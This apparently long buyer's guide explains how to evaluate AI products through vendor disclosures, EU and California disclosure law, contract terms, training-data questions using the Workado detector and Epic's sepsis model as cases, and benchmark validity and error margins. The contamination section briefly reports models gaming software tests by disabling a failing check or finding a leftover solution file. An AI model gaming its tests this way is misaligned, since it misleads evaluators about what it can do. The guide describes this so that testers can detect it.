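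Many vendors also build on other companies' models. Those using a model such as GPT-4 said they could not describe its training data because they had no access to information about it. Several people suggested adding standard options to the FactSheet for commonly used models. The problem affects only part of the FactSheet, because a vendor knows what data and instructions it has added and can test its finished product without knowing how the underlying model was made.

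Some vendors treated the FactSheet mainly as advertising. One hoped to "maximize the eyeballs" on its entry in the searchable registry. Some buyers also wanted something close to advertising. A finance specialist at a small city did not want technical details and asked only how the product would solve the problem.

Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the FactSheet works better as the start of a conversation than as an assessment. They advise the coalition not to base its quality certification on FactSheets alone, and advise governments to follow up on vague answers. For example, when a vendor writes that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process", a buyer can ask what the reviewers do. One privacy specialist recalled a vendor that answered as well as it could because it "felt safe in the relationship".

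The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence for the gaps in the documents. It comes mostly from interviews, and the researchers did not compare what vendors disclosed before and after such conversations. They also did the study in partnership with the coalition's leaders. Even if follow-up questions work, the answers help only the buyer who asked, unless buyers share them. The researchers suggest that governments share their experiences with products through peer networks.

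It is not yet clear whether compulsory disclosure would make vendors' answers better or more guarded. There is little experience to go on, because the main legal duties are recent or still to come.

| Rule | Who must disclose | What | To whom | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Providers of high-risk systems | Expected accuracy, known limits and, when appropriate, details of the data | Organisations using the system | December 2027 or August 2028 |
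| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose models | Capabilities and limitations | Companies building on the model | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose models | Summary of training content | The public | August 2025 |
| California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI | Summary of training data on 12 topics | The public | January 2026 |

### European law

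The EU has postponed the rule that is most useful to buyers. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring and some in medical devices. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, a provider must supply instructions that state the accuracy it measured, the accuracy a customer can expect, and the metrics used. The instructions must also list known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. One of the 39 FactSheets gave "high accuracy" as an answer, which would not meet these requirements.

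The rule requires providers to give information about the training and test sets, and about performance for particular groups of people, only "when appropriate". A buyer and a vendor could easily disagree about when that is.

Article 13 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 13 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

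A vendor that lawfully put a system on the EU market before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. In 2029 an employer could therefore buy hiring software that first went on sale in 2026 and have no right to the Article 13 instructions. Since vendors update software often, how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on which updates count as significant. The July law also simplifies documentation duties for small and medium-sized companies and for somewhat larger ones, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute.

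The rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have been in force since 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 53*. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, a model's developer must give companies that plan to build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations, subject to protection for trade secrets. Only regulators can get a fuller file on training, testing and evaluation results, and they must request it. Developers of open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risks.

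Vendors in Europe have a right to information about the models they use, but a hospital or school that buys the finished product does not. These buyers can ask the vendor what the model's developer provided. If the developer provided too little, the vendor can complain to the European Commission through the procedure described in *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The vendor has to identify itself and give reasons, ideally with evidence. The Commission handles complaints confidentially, but a small company may still hesitate to complain about a supplier it cannot easily replace.

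The summary of training content is public, and developers of open-source models must publish one too. Under the EU's template, issued in July 2025, the summary names large public datasets and the web domains from which the developer took the most material. A buyer can learn roughly where a model's knowledge comes from, but rarely whether a particular document or test question was in the training data.

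### US law

California's AB 2013 has required similar summaries since 1 January 2026 for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, so it would not cover a program that only scores a patient's risk of sepsis. The law covers systems released since the start of 2022 and also binds companies that substantially modify someone else's system (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). A vendor that fine-tunes another company's model and offers the result to the public may therefore have to publish its own summary.

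The 12 topics in California's AB 2013 include the datasets' sources or owners, their size, whether they contain personal or copyrighted material, and when the developer collected them. The statute, as reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, defines training to include testing and validation, so the topics also apply to data used for those purposes. None of the topics covers how well the system performed, so a developer can comply fully without publishing any test results.

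On some readings of the law, a developer can comply with very little detail. The law calls for a "high-level summary", which replaced a stricter requirement to describe each dataset. The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup notes that some developers may offer one collective summary of all their data, but considers this arguably contrary to the law's text and purpose. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's summary groups the data across its systems into broad sources, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and synthetic data. This does little to help a buyer tell one OpenAI model from another.

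Elon Musk's company xAI is asking the courts to strike down the law. It argues that California is forcing it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, and that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that the summaries are factual product information that helps people compare systems and judge where their biases might come from, and that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to reveal. *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a page by the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation that filed a brief in the case, also supports a relaxed standard of review for accurate disclosures about commercial products.

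In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block California's AI data disclosure law while the case continues, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win (Claims Journal, *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). An appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November. Developers must comply in the meantime. At the hearing, one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. If the court sides with xAI on the limits of that power, other states may find it harder to require more detailed disclosures, including test results.

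The US federal government has relied more on its power as a customer. In memorandum M-25-22, issued in April 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write contracts that let them monitor and evaluate the AI they buy. In December 2025, it added in memorandum M-26-04 that agencies buying large language models should obtain basic documents, including a model, system or data card. The memoranda bind agencies directly, but bind vendors only through their contracts. Private companies gain nothing directly, though they can ask vendors for the documents those vendors already prepare for federal customers.

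Hospitals have had a more specific rule. Federal regulations issued in 2024 required developers of certified health record software to give users 31 items of information about the predictive tools they supplied, including details of the training data and any external validation. Those items would cover much of what a hospital needs to ask about a sepsis model. In December 2025 the health department proposed dropping the requirement, so hospitals have good reason to require the same information in their contracts.

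### What a contract can add

A contract can cover any product, and buyers can use one before 2027. The GovAI Coalition published standard contract clauses alongside the FactSheet in March 2024. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, called both documents critical to reforming AI purchasing, though one of its authors worked for San José, which founded the coalition.

The simplest step is to attach the vendor's answers to the contract and have the vendor warrant that they are accurate. A false answer is then a breach of contract. The contract can also require the vendor to keep the documents current and to pass on what it receives from the developer of the underlying model. The parties can sign a confidentiality agreement that covers sensitive details but still lets the buyer show those details to an auditor. A public agency must first check whether its public records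 law allows such an agreement.

Making a vendor liable for its answers may also make it more cautious. A company that advertises 95% accuracy might agree to guarantee only 85%, which is useful for a buyer to know before signing. Some caution is reasonable, because the vendor does not control which cases the customer runs through the system. A fair guarantee would therefore cover sensitivity and specificity, rather than PPV, on a test set that both sides accept.

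To make use of a right to test, the buyer needs access to the version and settings it will use, and enough capacity to run a meaningful number of cases. It should be able to export the outputs and bring in outside testers. The contract should also bar the vendor from training or tuning the system on the test cases, because that would make later tests on those cases worthless. If the vendor can replace the model during the contract, the buyer will want the right to repeat the test.

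Testing a system does little for a buyer who has to pay regardless of the result. The Open Contracting Partnership recommends a paid pilot before full deployment, payments that depend on tested functionality, short initial terms, and a clause that allows the buyer to leave with 60 to 90 days' notice. Large customers can insist on such terms more easily than small ones, which often have to accept a vendor's standard contract. Shared templates help small agencies draft these terms but do not give them a large agency's bargaining power.

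Some standard contracts also forbid customers from publishing test results. Lawyers call this a DeWitt clause, after the computer scientist David DeWitt. In the 1980s his team published tests in which Oracle's database did poorly, and Oracle then barred its customers from publishing such results without permission. Vendors argue that a careless test can misrepresent a product, and a badly configured system will score badly, but requiring permission also lets vendors approve flattering results and block the rest.

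Vendors can guard against careless tests without banning publication. Amazon and Google have let customers of their cloud services publish benchmarks that include enough detail for others to repeat them. In the US, under rules that followed the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, developers of certified health record software generally may not stop customers from discussing its usability, its security or their experience with it. Buyers of most other AI products have no comparable protection, so they need to check for a publication ban before they sign. If the vendor will not remove the ban, the buyer can ask for permission to share results privately with auditors, regulators and other customers.

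## What should one ask about the training data?

An AI system usually works best on cases like those it learned from, so buyers who ask about its training data can learn where to expect problems before testing it. They need to know where the data came from, which people and years it covers, who labelled it, what the developer left out, whether any input reveals the answer the system is supposed to predict, and whether the vendor will train on customers' data. Few vendors volunteer all this, so buyers also need to recognise evasive answers.

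### Where did the data come from?

In a good answer, the vendor names the sources, gives the amount from each, and says who trained the model if the vendor did not. If the vendor lists only types of material, without amounts or origins, the answer is evasive and may conceal that the system was trained on writing, images or records quite unlike the buyer's.

Workado, an Arizona company formerly named Content at Scale AI, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, mainly to marketers, students and other writers. It advertised 98% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and said the detector was "trained on blog posts, Wikipedia, essays, and more".

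The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, investigated these claims. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had not built or trained the model. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text, then published it for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by human researchers and half by ChatGPT. The training data contained no blog posts, no Wikipedia entries and nothing from Claude, Bard or GPT-4.

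Workado could have found most of this out by reading the students' documentation. Sivesind and Winje's *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models* lists 12 detectors, with the datasets and number of examples used for each. The academic detector of the type Workado used was 98.2% accurate, but that was measured on research abstracts. The students had also trained detectors on Wikipedia text, alone or mixed with abstracts. The mixed version did worse on abstracts, scoring 0.83 on a measure that combines sensitivity and PPV, compared with 0.98 for the academic version.

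The students had also tested the academic detector on other kinds of writing and posted the results. Its best accuracy on a mix of human and AI-written non-academic text was 74.5%, and it detected only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. Workado ran no tests of its own on non-academic text and advertised the result from the tests on abstracts.

When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it said independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content, and an official called the product no better than a coin toss. According to the complaint, the 53% is the detector's sensitivity, and the testers were independent of Workado but had built the model themselves. If both figures come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI-written texts, specificity was about 96%. The detector would then have missed almost half of the AI-written texts but rarely flagged human-written ones,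 which is better than a coin toss but far from what customers paid for.

The FTC made its order final on 21 August 2025, by a vote of 3–0. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and the order includes no fine. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, Workado may make claims about how well its products detect AI-generated content only if the claims are not misleading and the company already has competent and reliable evidence for them. It must keep that evidence, including the test data, their sources, the steps it took to avoid overlap with the training data, and its reasons for thinking the test data suit the product's expected uses. It had 180 days to email existing subscribers about the settlement. It must also report on its compliance after one year and annually for three more, and create advertising and business records for ten years. The order lasts 20 years, and each violation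 can carry a penalty of up to $53,088.

Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing as well. The agency declined, reasoning that the ban on unsupported claims already protected consumers. Its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) had listed a requirement that Workado describe the evidence on its website, but the final order omits this requirement. Workado therefore has to keep records that its customers have no right to see. Other buyers can still request the same kinds of records that the FTC listed.

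### Which population and period do the data cover?

A good answer gives places, dates and numbers. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) give one in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* for the second version of Epic's sepsis model, which they tested at Mass General Brigham, a nine-hospital group based in Boston. The hospital group trained its copy on about 250,000 visits and stays by adults between January and May 2023. The test ran from March to August 2024 and shared no cases with the training data. These dates show that the model learned from no summer or autumn cases, but that the test covered the summer.

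An answer such as "millions of records from leading hospitals" gives a buyer nothing to compare with its own patients. Epic developed the first version of its sepsis model on data from three healthcare organisations that it did not name. The omission mattered because the model's performance varied with the kind of hospital. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a study in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. Such patients may be hard for any model to assess, so the finding does not prove that the training data contained too few of them, but a cancer centre would still want to know how many cancer patients the data included.

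The date of the training data matters most when the thing to be detected keeps changing. The Norwegian students' detector was trained to recognise text from the 2023 version of ChatGPT. A university that bought it today would be using it to look for text from chatbots that did not exist when the students collected their examples.

### Who labelled the data, and by what rule?

Each training example has a label, which is the answer the system learns to reproduce. The Norwegian students could label their abstracts with certainty because they knew which ones ChatGPT had written. Most buyers will meet harder cases, where someone had to judge the answer or write a rule to extract it from old records.

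The label Epic chose for its first sepsis model did not quite match what hospitals wanted to predict. Tech Brew (2021), citing the health news site Stat News, reported that Epic had trained the model to flag when doctors would bill for sepsis treatment, which does not always coincide with the first symptoms. "It's essentially trying to predict what physicians are already doing," said Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers behind the 2021 Michigan test. A hiring program trained on managers' past decisions has the same weakness, because it learns to predict whom managers would choose rather than who would do the job well.

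The choice of rule for labelling cases can also change the score, so a vendor could truthfully advertise different figures for the same model. Dutta and colleagues tested one model on 198,494 visits and stays using three established definitions of sepsis. Under a definition common in research, there were 5,832 cases and the AUROC was 0.89. Under one based on the federal rules for hospital quality reporting, there were 2,366 cases and the AUROC was 0.94. Under a third, designed for public health surveillance, there were 3,881 cases and the AUROC was 0.85.

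Labels can also be wrong about timing. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels* reports a study in which 153 clinicians at three medical centres read descriptions based on eight real sepsis cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the onset of sepsis under the research definition. A model that warned staff three hours before that onset would look useful in a test, but its warning would come four hours after these clinicians would, on average, have started treatment.

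If a supplier says only that its data was "annotated by experts", the buyer still needs to know what qualifications the labellers had, what written rule they followed, how many people judged each case and how often they disagreed. Frequent disagreement limits how well any system could score, because some of the "right" answers are a matter of opinion.

### What did the developer leave out?

Developers nearly always remove some cases from the training data, often for good reasons. *Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting* describes a model built from admissions to Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis between January 2012 and June 2019. The researchers left out psychiatric and obstetric patients, because staff record measurements for them at very different rates. They also left out stays under 12 hours or over 30 days, patients who had recently had surgery, and those already in intensive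 care. A hospital reading this list would know it had no basis for using the model in its maternity ward.

"We cleaned the data to ensure quality" could mean that the developer corrected typing errors or that it discarded every ambiguous case. A system that learned only from clear cases may do badly on ambiguous ones, which are often where buyers most want help. The vendor can show which happened by stating how many cases it had before and after each cleaning step.

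Some omissions are harder to spot because they follow from the labelling rule. The research definition of sepsis counts a patient only if doctors ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. As Wong and colleagues acknowledge, this misses anyone with sepsis whom doctors never treated for it. Version 2 of Epic's model learns from this definition, so its training data label those patients, whom an early warning could have helped most, as not having sepsis.

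### Which inputs could give away the answer?

Leakage occurs when an input reveals the answer during testing but is missing in real use, or arrives too late to help. Epic's first sepsis model was open to this problem because its inputs included antibiotic orders. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. Once the order enters the patient's record, the model's score rises. At three o'clock the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. In testing, this would count as up to three hours' warning, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis before the score rose.

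To find out how much this mattered, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues examined 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020 (*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, 2024). Sepsis occurred in 3,766 of them. The researchers calculated the model's performance three times from scores it had already produced, each time discarding more of the later scores. They treated the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that can show when organs are short of oxygen) as a sign that doctors had begun to act. In 85% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

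| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay, even after sepsis began | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before the criteria and before doctors began to act | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before doctors acted, a widely used AI tool for detecting sepsis early ranked patients no better than guessing would. Jenna Wiens, who led the research, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* that some of the tool's data probably reflect doctors' suspicions that a patient has sepsis.

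Leakage probably does not explain the whole fall. Less information is available early in a stay, so prediction would be harder for any model. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47, so as a rough estimate more than half of Epic's drop might have happened without leakage. The method may also have understated both models' performance, because it used each patient's highest score. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within about five hours, while those without it stayed for a median of 86 hours and had much longer to reach a high score.

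Epic responded that the model helps patients in practice. It told Becker's Hospital Review, for *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*, that other organisations had published results showing 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and antibiotics given about 40 minutes sooner. These results are compatible with the Michigan finding, because an alert that repeats one doctor's suspicion to a nurse or pharmacist might still speed up treatment. But Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics, so a hospital could not count on the benefit.

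The second version depends much less on what doctors have already done. When Wong and colleagues excluded scores produced after the first sign of clinical suspicion, its AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 at any of the four health systems. Dutta and colleagues saw no fall, under the research definition, when they excluded scores produced after the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics. However, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they excluded scores produced after the first lactate order.

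Buyers outside medicine can look for the same problem. A program that predicts which subscribers will cancel could score very well by using calls to the cancellation line. To find such an input, the buyer needs a full list of inputs, not a description such as "hundreds of variables". The list needs to show when each input becomes available and whether staff enter it because they already suspect the answer.

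### Will the vendor train on customers' data?

A vendor might use a customer's data to adjust that customer's own copy of the model, as with version 2 of the sepsis model, or to improve a shared model that every customer uses. Local adjustment can make a system fit its users better. Shared training may also improve the product, but it exposes the customer's information to more people. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, cite several studies in which language models reproduced text from their training data. A shared model trained on a law firm's confidential memo could in principle reproduce it in an answer to a rival firm.

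Retraining a system on customers' records can also let its earlier outputs affect its labels. If sepsis alerts prompt clinicians to place orders that later count as evidence of sepsis, some false alarms will be labeled as true cases in the next round of training data.

A buyer should find out whether the vendor trains on inputs, outputs or staff corrections, whose copy of the model it trains, and whether the company that supplies the underlying model may do the same. A statement such as "We may use data to improve our services" does not answer these questions. The buyer should also ask what the vendor means by deletion, because erasing a record from a database does not remove its effect on a model that has already learned from it.

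### When nobody will disclose the training data

A vendor that builds on another company's general-purpose model can still answer all the questions above for any examples it used to fine-tune that model. If the product looks things up in a collection of documents, the vendor can say what the collection contains and how often it is updated. The vendor of a legal research tool, for example, can name the courts and years its collection covers.

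The vendor should also give the model's training cutoff and the date the documents were last updated. A tool with a cutoff in January and a case database updated nightly could find a ruling from June. But if the search missed that ruling, the model might answer from the older law it learned in training.

Outsiders can infer a little about the training data from the model's behaviour. With search switched off, a tester can estimate when the data ends by asking about events month by month and noting when correct answers become less frequent. Weak results in a language or specialist field suggest that the data contained little of it, although they could have other causes. If a model can continue a long and distinctive passage word for word, the passage was very probably in its training data, but failure to do so doesn't show that the passage was absent. The model's own description of its training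 data is weak evidence, because it can produce a plausible answer without having the information.

Researchers have developed more formal tests of whether a particular text was in a model's training data, known as membership inference. Most check whether the model predicts the text unusually well. One of the simplest compares how well the model predicts the text with how much an ordinary file-compression program can shrink it.

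These tests are not very accurate. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tried 18 of them on OLMo 2, a family of language models with fully public training data, so the right answers were known. It compared training texts with similar texts from outside the training data, always matching them on vocabulary, and on quality and date where possible. The best tests had an average AUROC of 0.68, so given one text from each group, they would rank the two the wrong way round about a third of the time. The tests did better on curated maths problems than on ordinary web pages or academic papers.

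Some earlier studies reported better results, but many compared old texts with new ones. A test can do well on that comparison by detecting differences in topic or wording unrelated to training. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two groups, the AUROC of some tests moved by as much as 0.42. The tests also need the probabilities the model assigns to each word, which many finished products do not show.

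A developer can weaken such tests by rewording its data. Ertan and colleagues fine-tuned one language model on original documents and others on paraphrases of them, then applied nine tests. The tests found signs of the originals but did much worse on the paraphrases, even though the models had learned the content. The researchers conclude that this kind of evidence alone cannot settle a copyright dispute. They note that in a 2025 US case over Anthropic's use of books, the court relied on documents and the company's admissions, with no technical analysis of the model.

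Whole collections may be easier to detect in training data than single texts. According to *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025), the trace of any one text weakens as models grow and train on more data with fewer repetitions, so newer methods combine faint signals from many texts. That could help a publisher looking for its archive or an evaluator worried that a benchmark had leaked, but it would do little for someone asking about a single document.

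### Is it enough to test the buyer's own cases?

Because so much is undisclosed, some buyers may decide to ignore the training data and judge a system by how it behaves on their own cases. There is a good argument for this, since well-documented data do not guarantee good performance and a model of unknown origin may do the job well. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to test the sepsis model locally.

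Such a test would quickly have shown that Workado's detector performed worse than advertised. A marketing agency that knew nothing about Norway or research abstracts could have generated 50 blog posts with a chatbot and run them through it. The detector would have flagged about 49 of them at the advertised rate, but only about 27 at the rate the students found.

The first sepsis model is harder to reconcile with this view. Michigan had its own patients' records, but a careless test on them would have given an AUROC of 0.87. The result became useful only once researchers asked which inputs could reveal the answer and when those inputs entered the record. Buyers who check a system against their own past decisions can be similarly misled, because the system may match those decisions, including the errors in them.

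Local tests also reveal little about rare cases. If a group of patients makes up 1% of admissions, a trial of 500 will include about five of them, too few to reveal anything but a gross failure. If the hospital knew that the developer had left that group out of the training data, it would know to collect more such cases before relying on the system for those patients. Accuracy tests also can't show whether the vendor had the right to use its training data, or what it plans to do with the buyer's data.

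## What should one ask about how the system was tested?

A vendor's test report can mislead even if every number in it is correct, because someone chose which questions to ask, which answers to count as right, which settings to use and which results to publish. Buyers and auditors can ask about all of these choices without seeing inside the model.

### Does the test resemble the intended use?

Suppose a vendor claims that its product "understands contracts" and cites a high score on multiple-choice questions about contract law. A product could earn that score by recalling textbook definitions and still miss a clause on page 40 that contradicts one on page 3. The test would then have low construct validity, which is the degree to which a score is evidence of the ability it is supposed to measure.

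In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 language model benchmarks from leading research conferences. They distinguished the ability each benchmark is meant to measure from the task, the scoring rule and the claims its creators make. GSM8K, for example, is meant to measure mathematical reasoning. Its task is to solve school word problems, and an answer scores only if it matches the key exactly.

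Almost all the papers had a weakness. About 78% defined the ability they were testing, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity. Taking questions from convenient sources also causes problems. For example, an exam that bans calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how the model handles larger numbers.

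These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately. They also describe academic benchmarks up to 2024. Vendors often publish no description of their private tests.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Two tests of the same ability should rank models similarly, and tests of different abilities should agree less. For capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, rankings from tests of different abilities often matched as closely as rankings from tests of the same ability. For safety, rankings often matched only weakly even when the tests supposedly measured the same thing.

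BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for recent commercial releases. But when scored by accuracy, its rankings of models were closer to those of reasoning tests than to those of other bias tests. A good BBQ score may therefore show mainly that a model reasons well. Weak agreement between bias tests means that one score cannot stand for bias in general. It does not prove that a test is bad, since two sound tests could define bias differently.

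The mix of cases in a test can also differ from the mix in the intended use. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.89 for the second version of Epic's sepsis model across all patients, but 68% of those patients had visited an emergency department and gone home without being admitted to that hospital. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. As with Epic's end-of-life tool, ranking patients was harder when all of them were ill, so a hospital that wants the model only for inpatients should not expect 0.89.

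Reading some of the test questions is an easy way to spot such differences. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends this in its guide for third-party evaluators and also advises them to record whether a benchmark measures the ability directly or only something related to it. A vendor that wants to keep its questions secret can show a few dozen that it no longer uses.

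### Who decided which answers were right?

When Dutta and colleagues tested Epic's model, its PPV and warning time, like its AUROC, depended on which of three definitions of sepsis they used. Sepsis-3, the research definition, is based on treatment of a suspected infection along with failing organs. SEP-1, which US hospitals use for quality reporting, is based on signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. The Adult Sepsis Event (ASE), used for public health surveillance, requires sustained antibiotic treatment. The PPVs and warning times below are for thresholds that balance sensitivity and specificity.

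| Definition | Share of stays with sepsis | AUROC | PPV | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| ASE | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

A vendor could get the best AUROC by choosing SEP-1, or the best PPV by choosing Sepsis-3, the definition the hospitals had used to train the model. SEP-1 has the lower PPV largely because it counts fewer than half as many cases. If SEP-1 cases had been as common as Sepsis-3 cases, with the same sensitivity and specificity, the PPV would have been about 15%.

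None of the three sepsis definitions is perfectly accurate. Sepsis-3 catches more infections than ASE but also includes more patients who turn out not to have an infection. A hospital should ask for results under the definition its staff will use to judge the alerts, and should ask whether the vendor counted patients or individual predictions.

Someone also has to check the test's answer key for errors. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes grading errors in τ-bench, a test in which AI agents handle customer service requests. An agent that solved a task correctly and confidently could be marked wrong and appear overconfident. When the Princeton researchers removed tasks with known errors, nearly every agent scored better at predicting its own success.

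Dutta and colleagues reviewed 35 patient records to confirm that their database searches applied the definitions correctly. A check of that size would reveal a common mistake. But even if all 35 records were right, as many as 8% of the rest could plausibly be wrong.

### Did another model do the marking?

Many tests of language models ask for free text, such as a summary or a piece of advice. Human marking is slow and expensive, so testers often give the answers to a second language model with marking instructions. Bean and colleagues found that 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed used a model as a judge at least some of the time, while 13.0% used human ratings.

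A judge's errors can distort comparisons as well as single scores. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. A product that is right 70% of the time would score 72.5%, which is close to its true accuracy, but one that is right 40% of the time would score 50%. The measured gap would be 22.5 points instead of 30 because the judge's errors raise the weaker product's score more.

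The International Network advises evaluators to compare the judge's marks with human marks on a representative sample of answers. Evaluators can also use several judges and measure how often they agree. A buyer should ask for the size of the human sample and for the two error rates separately, because a single agreement figure can hide a judge that is far too lenient towards wrong answers.

Marking by exact match avoids a judge's opinions, but a correct answer can lose the mark for being in the wrong format. Desai and colleagues found that, in some cases, model rankings were more similar between tests with the same format than between tests of the same ability.

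### Were the questions new to the model?

Contamination means that test questions or their answers were in the model's training data. If a model has memorized the answers to 60 questions in a 200-question test and gets 60% of the other 140 right, it scores 72%. If all the questions were new, it would score 60%.

Public benchmarks are especially exposed to contamination because developers collect training data from the web, where researchers publish their tests. Test designers also reuse data from existing benchmarks, as they did for 42.6% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues. Training on a benchmark's format can raise scores even if the model has never seen the questions. Outsiders can seldom prove contamination afterwards because current methods are poor at detecting whether a particular text was in a model's training data.

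A product with internet access can also look up the answers online during the test. The International Network lists other shortcuts that models have taken in tests of software work, such as disabling a check that the code would fail or finding a solution file that testers left behind. It recommends turning off internet access where the task does not need it and searching the transcripts for signs of cheating. If the customer's version will have internet access, the tester could instead use questions whose answers are not online.

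Secret test data are the most direct remedy. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched AI Technology Evaluation, a voluntary programme of blind tests. Under the plan in NIST (2026), outside organisations supply a task with unpublished data, and developers submit models for testing in a closed environment. NIST publishes the scores by name, with measures of uncertainty.

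The programme is still small. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests. One covers the control of quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that trap single electrons (641 trials). The others cover images of human genome variants (10,000 trials) and recognising public safety events in images (3,000). The programme launched with results from only one model. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tests, but PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that it has warned against reading too much into early results because there are so few tasks. None of the tests would yet help a city choose permit software, and vendors who expect to do badly can choose not to take part.

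Secrecy also makes a test harder to criticise. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of evaluators that hide some or all of their process. If outsiders cannot read the questions, they cannot find mistakes in the answer key or tell whether the test resembles their own work. Evaluators can reduce this problem by releasing a small sample of questions, or by letting an independent reviewer read all of them under a confidentiality agreement.

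Questions may not stay secret for long, either, because a tester who sends them to a model on the vendor's servers gives the vendor a copy. Even if a contract bars the vendor from training on test cases, the tester should have new questions for later rounds.

### How many questions and runs were there?

NIST's report AI 800-3, discussed in the first section, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider class of similar questions. The same score has a different margin of error for each.

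In an invented benchmark of 200 questions, a product always answers 120 correctly, always gets 40 wrong, and is right half the time on the remaining 40. It averages 140 correct answers per run, or 70%. If someone repeats the test on the same questions, only the 40 uncertain ones can change the score. The standard error for one run, a measure of how much the score varies by chance, is √(40 × 0.5 × 0.5) / 200, or 1.6 percentage points. The 95% margin is about twice that, or ±3.1 points.

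The margin for generalized accuracy must also allow for the choice of questions. The standard error is now √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 points, so the margin is ±6.4 points. The table shows what happens if the tester collects ten times as many answers, either by repeating the questions or by adding new ones in the same proportions.

| 95% margin of error, in percentage points | 200 questions, one run | 200 questions, ten runs | 2,000 questions, one run |
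|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | ±3.1 | ±1.0 | ±1.0 |
| Generalized accuracy | ±6.4 | ±5.6 | ±2.0 |

A vendor that ran 200 questions ten times could honestly report 70% with a margin of ±1.0. A buyer should use ±5.6 because their questions will be different. Collecting 2,000 new questions takes more work than repeating 200 old ones, but the buyer learns much more from the results.

Even the wider margin is valid only if the questions are a random sample of the relevant kind. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 17.1% used any random sampling and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

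Repeated runs are useful because they show whether failures are predictable. Two products might each complete 70% of tasks, but one always succeeds on the same 70%, while the other has a 70% chance of succeeding on any task. If each task were run five times, the first product would complete 70% of the tasks in all five runs, and the second only about 17%. Users of the first product can learn which tasks not to give it.

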